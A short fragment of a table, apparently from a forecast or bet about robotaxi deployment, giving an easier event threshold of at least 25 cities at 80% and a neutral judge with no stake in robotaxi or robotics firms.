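| Easier event | The same in at least 25 cities, 80% |
| Judge | Someone with no stake in a robotaxi or robotics company |
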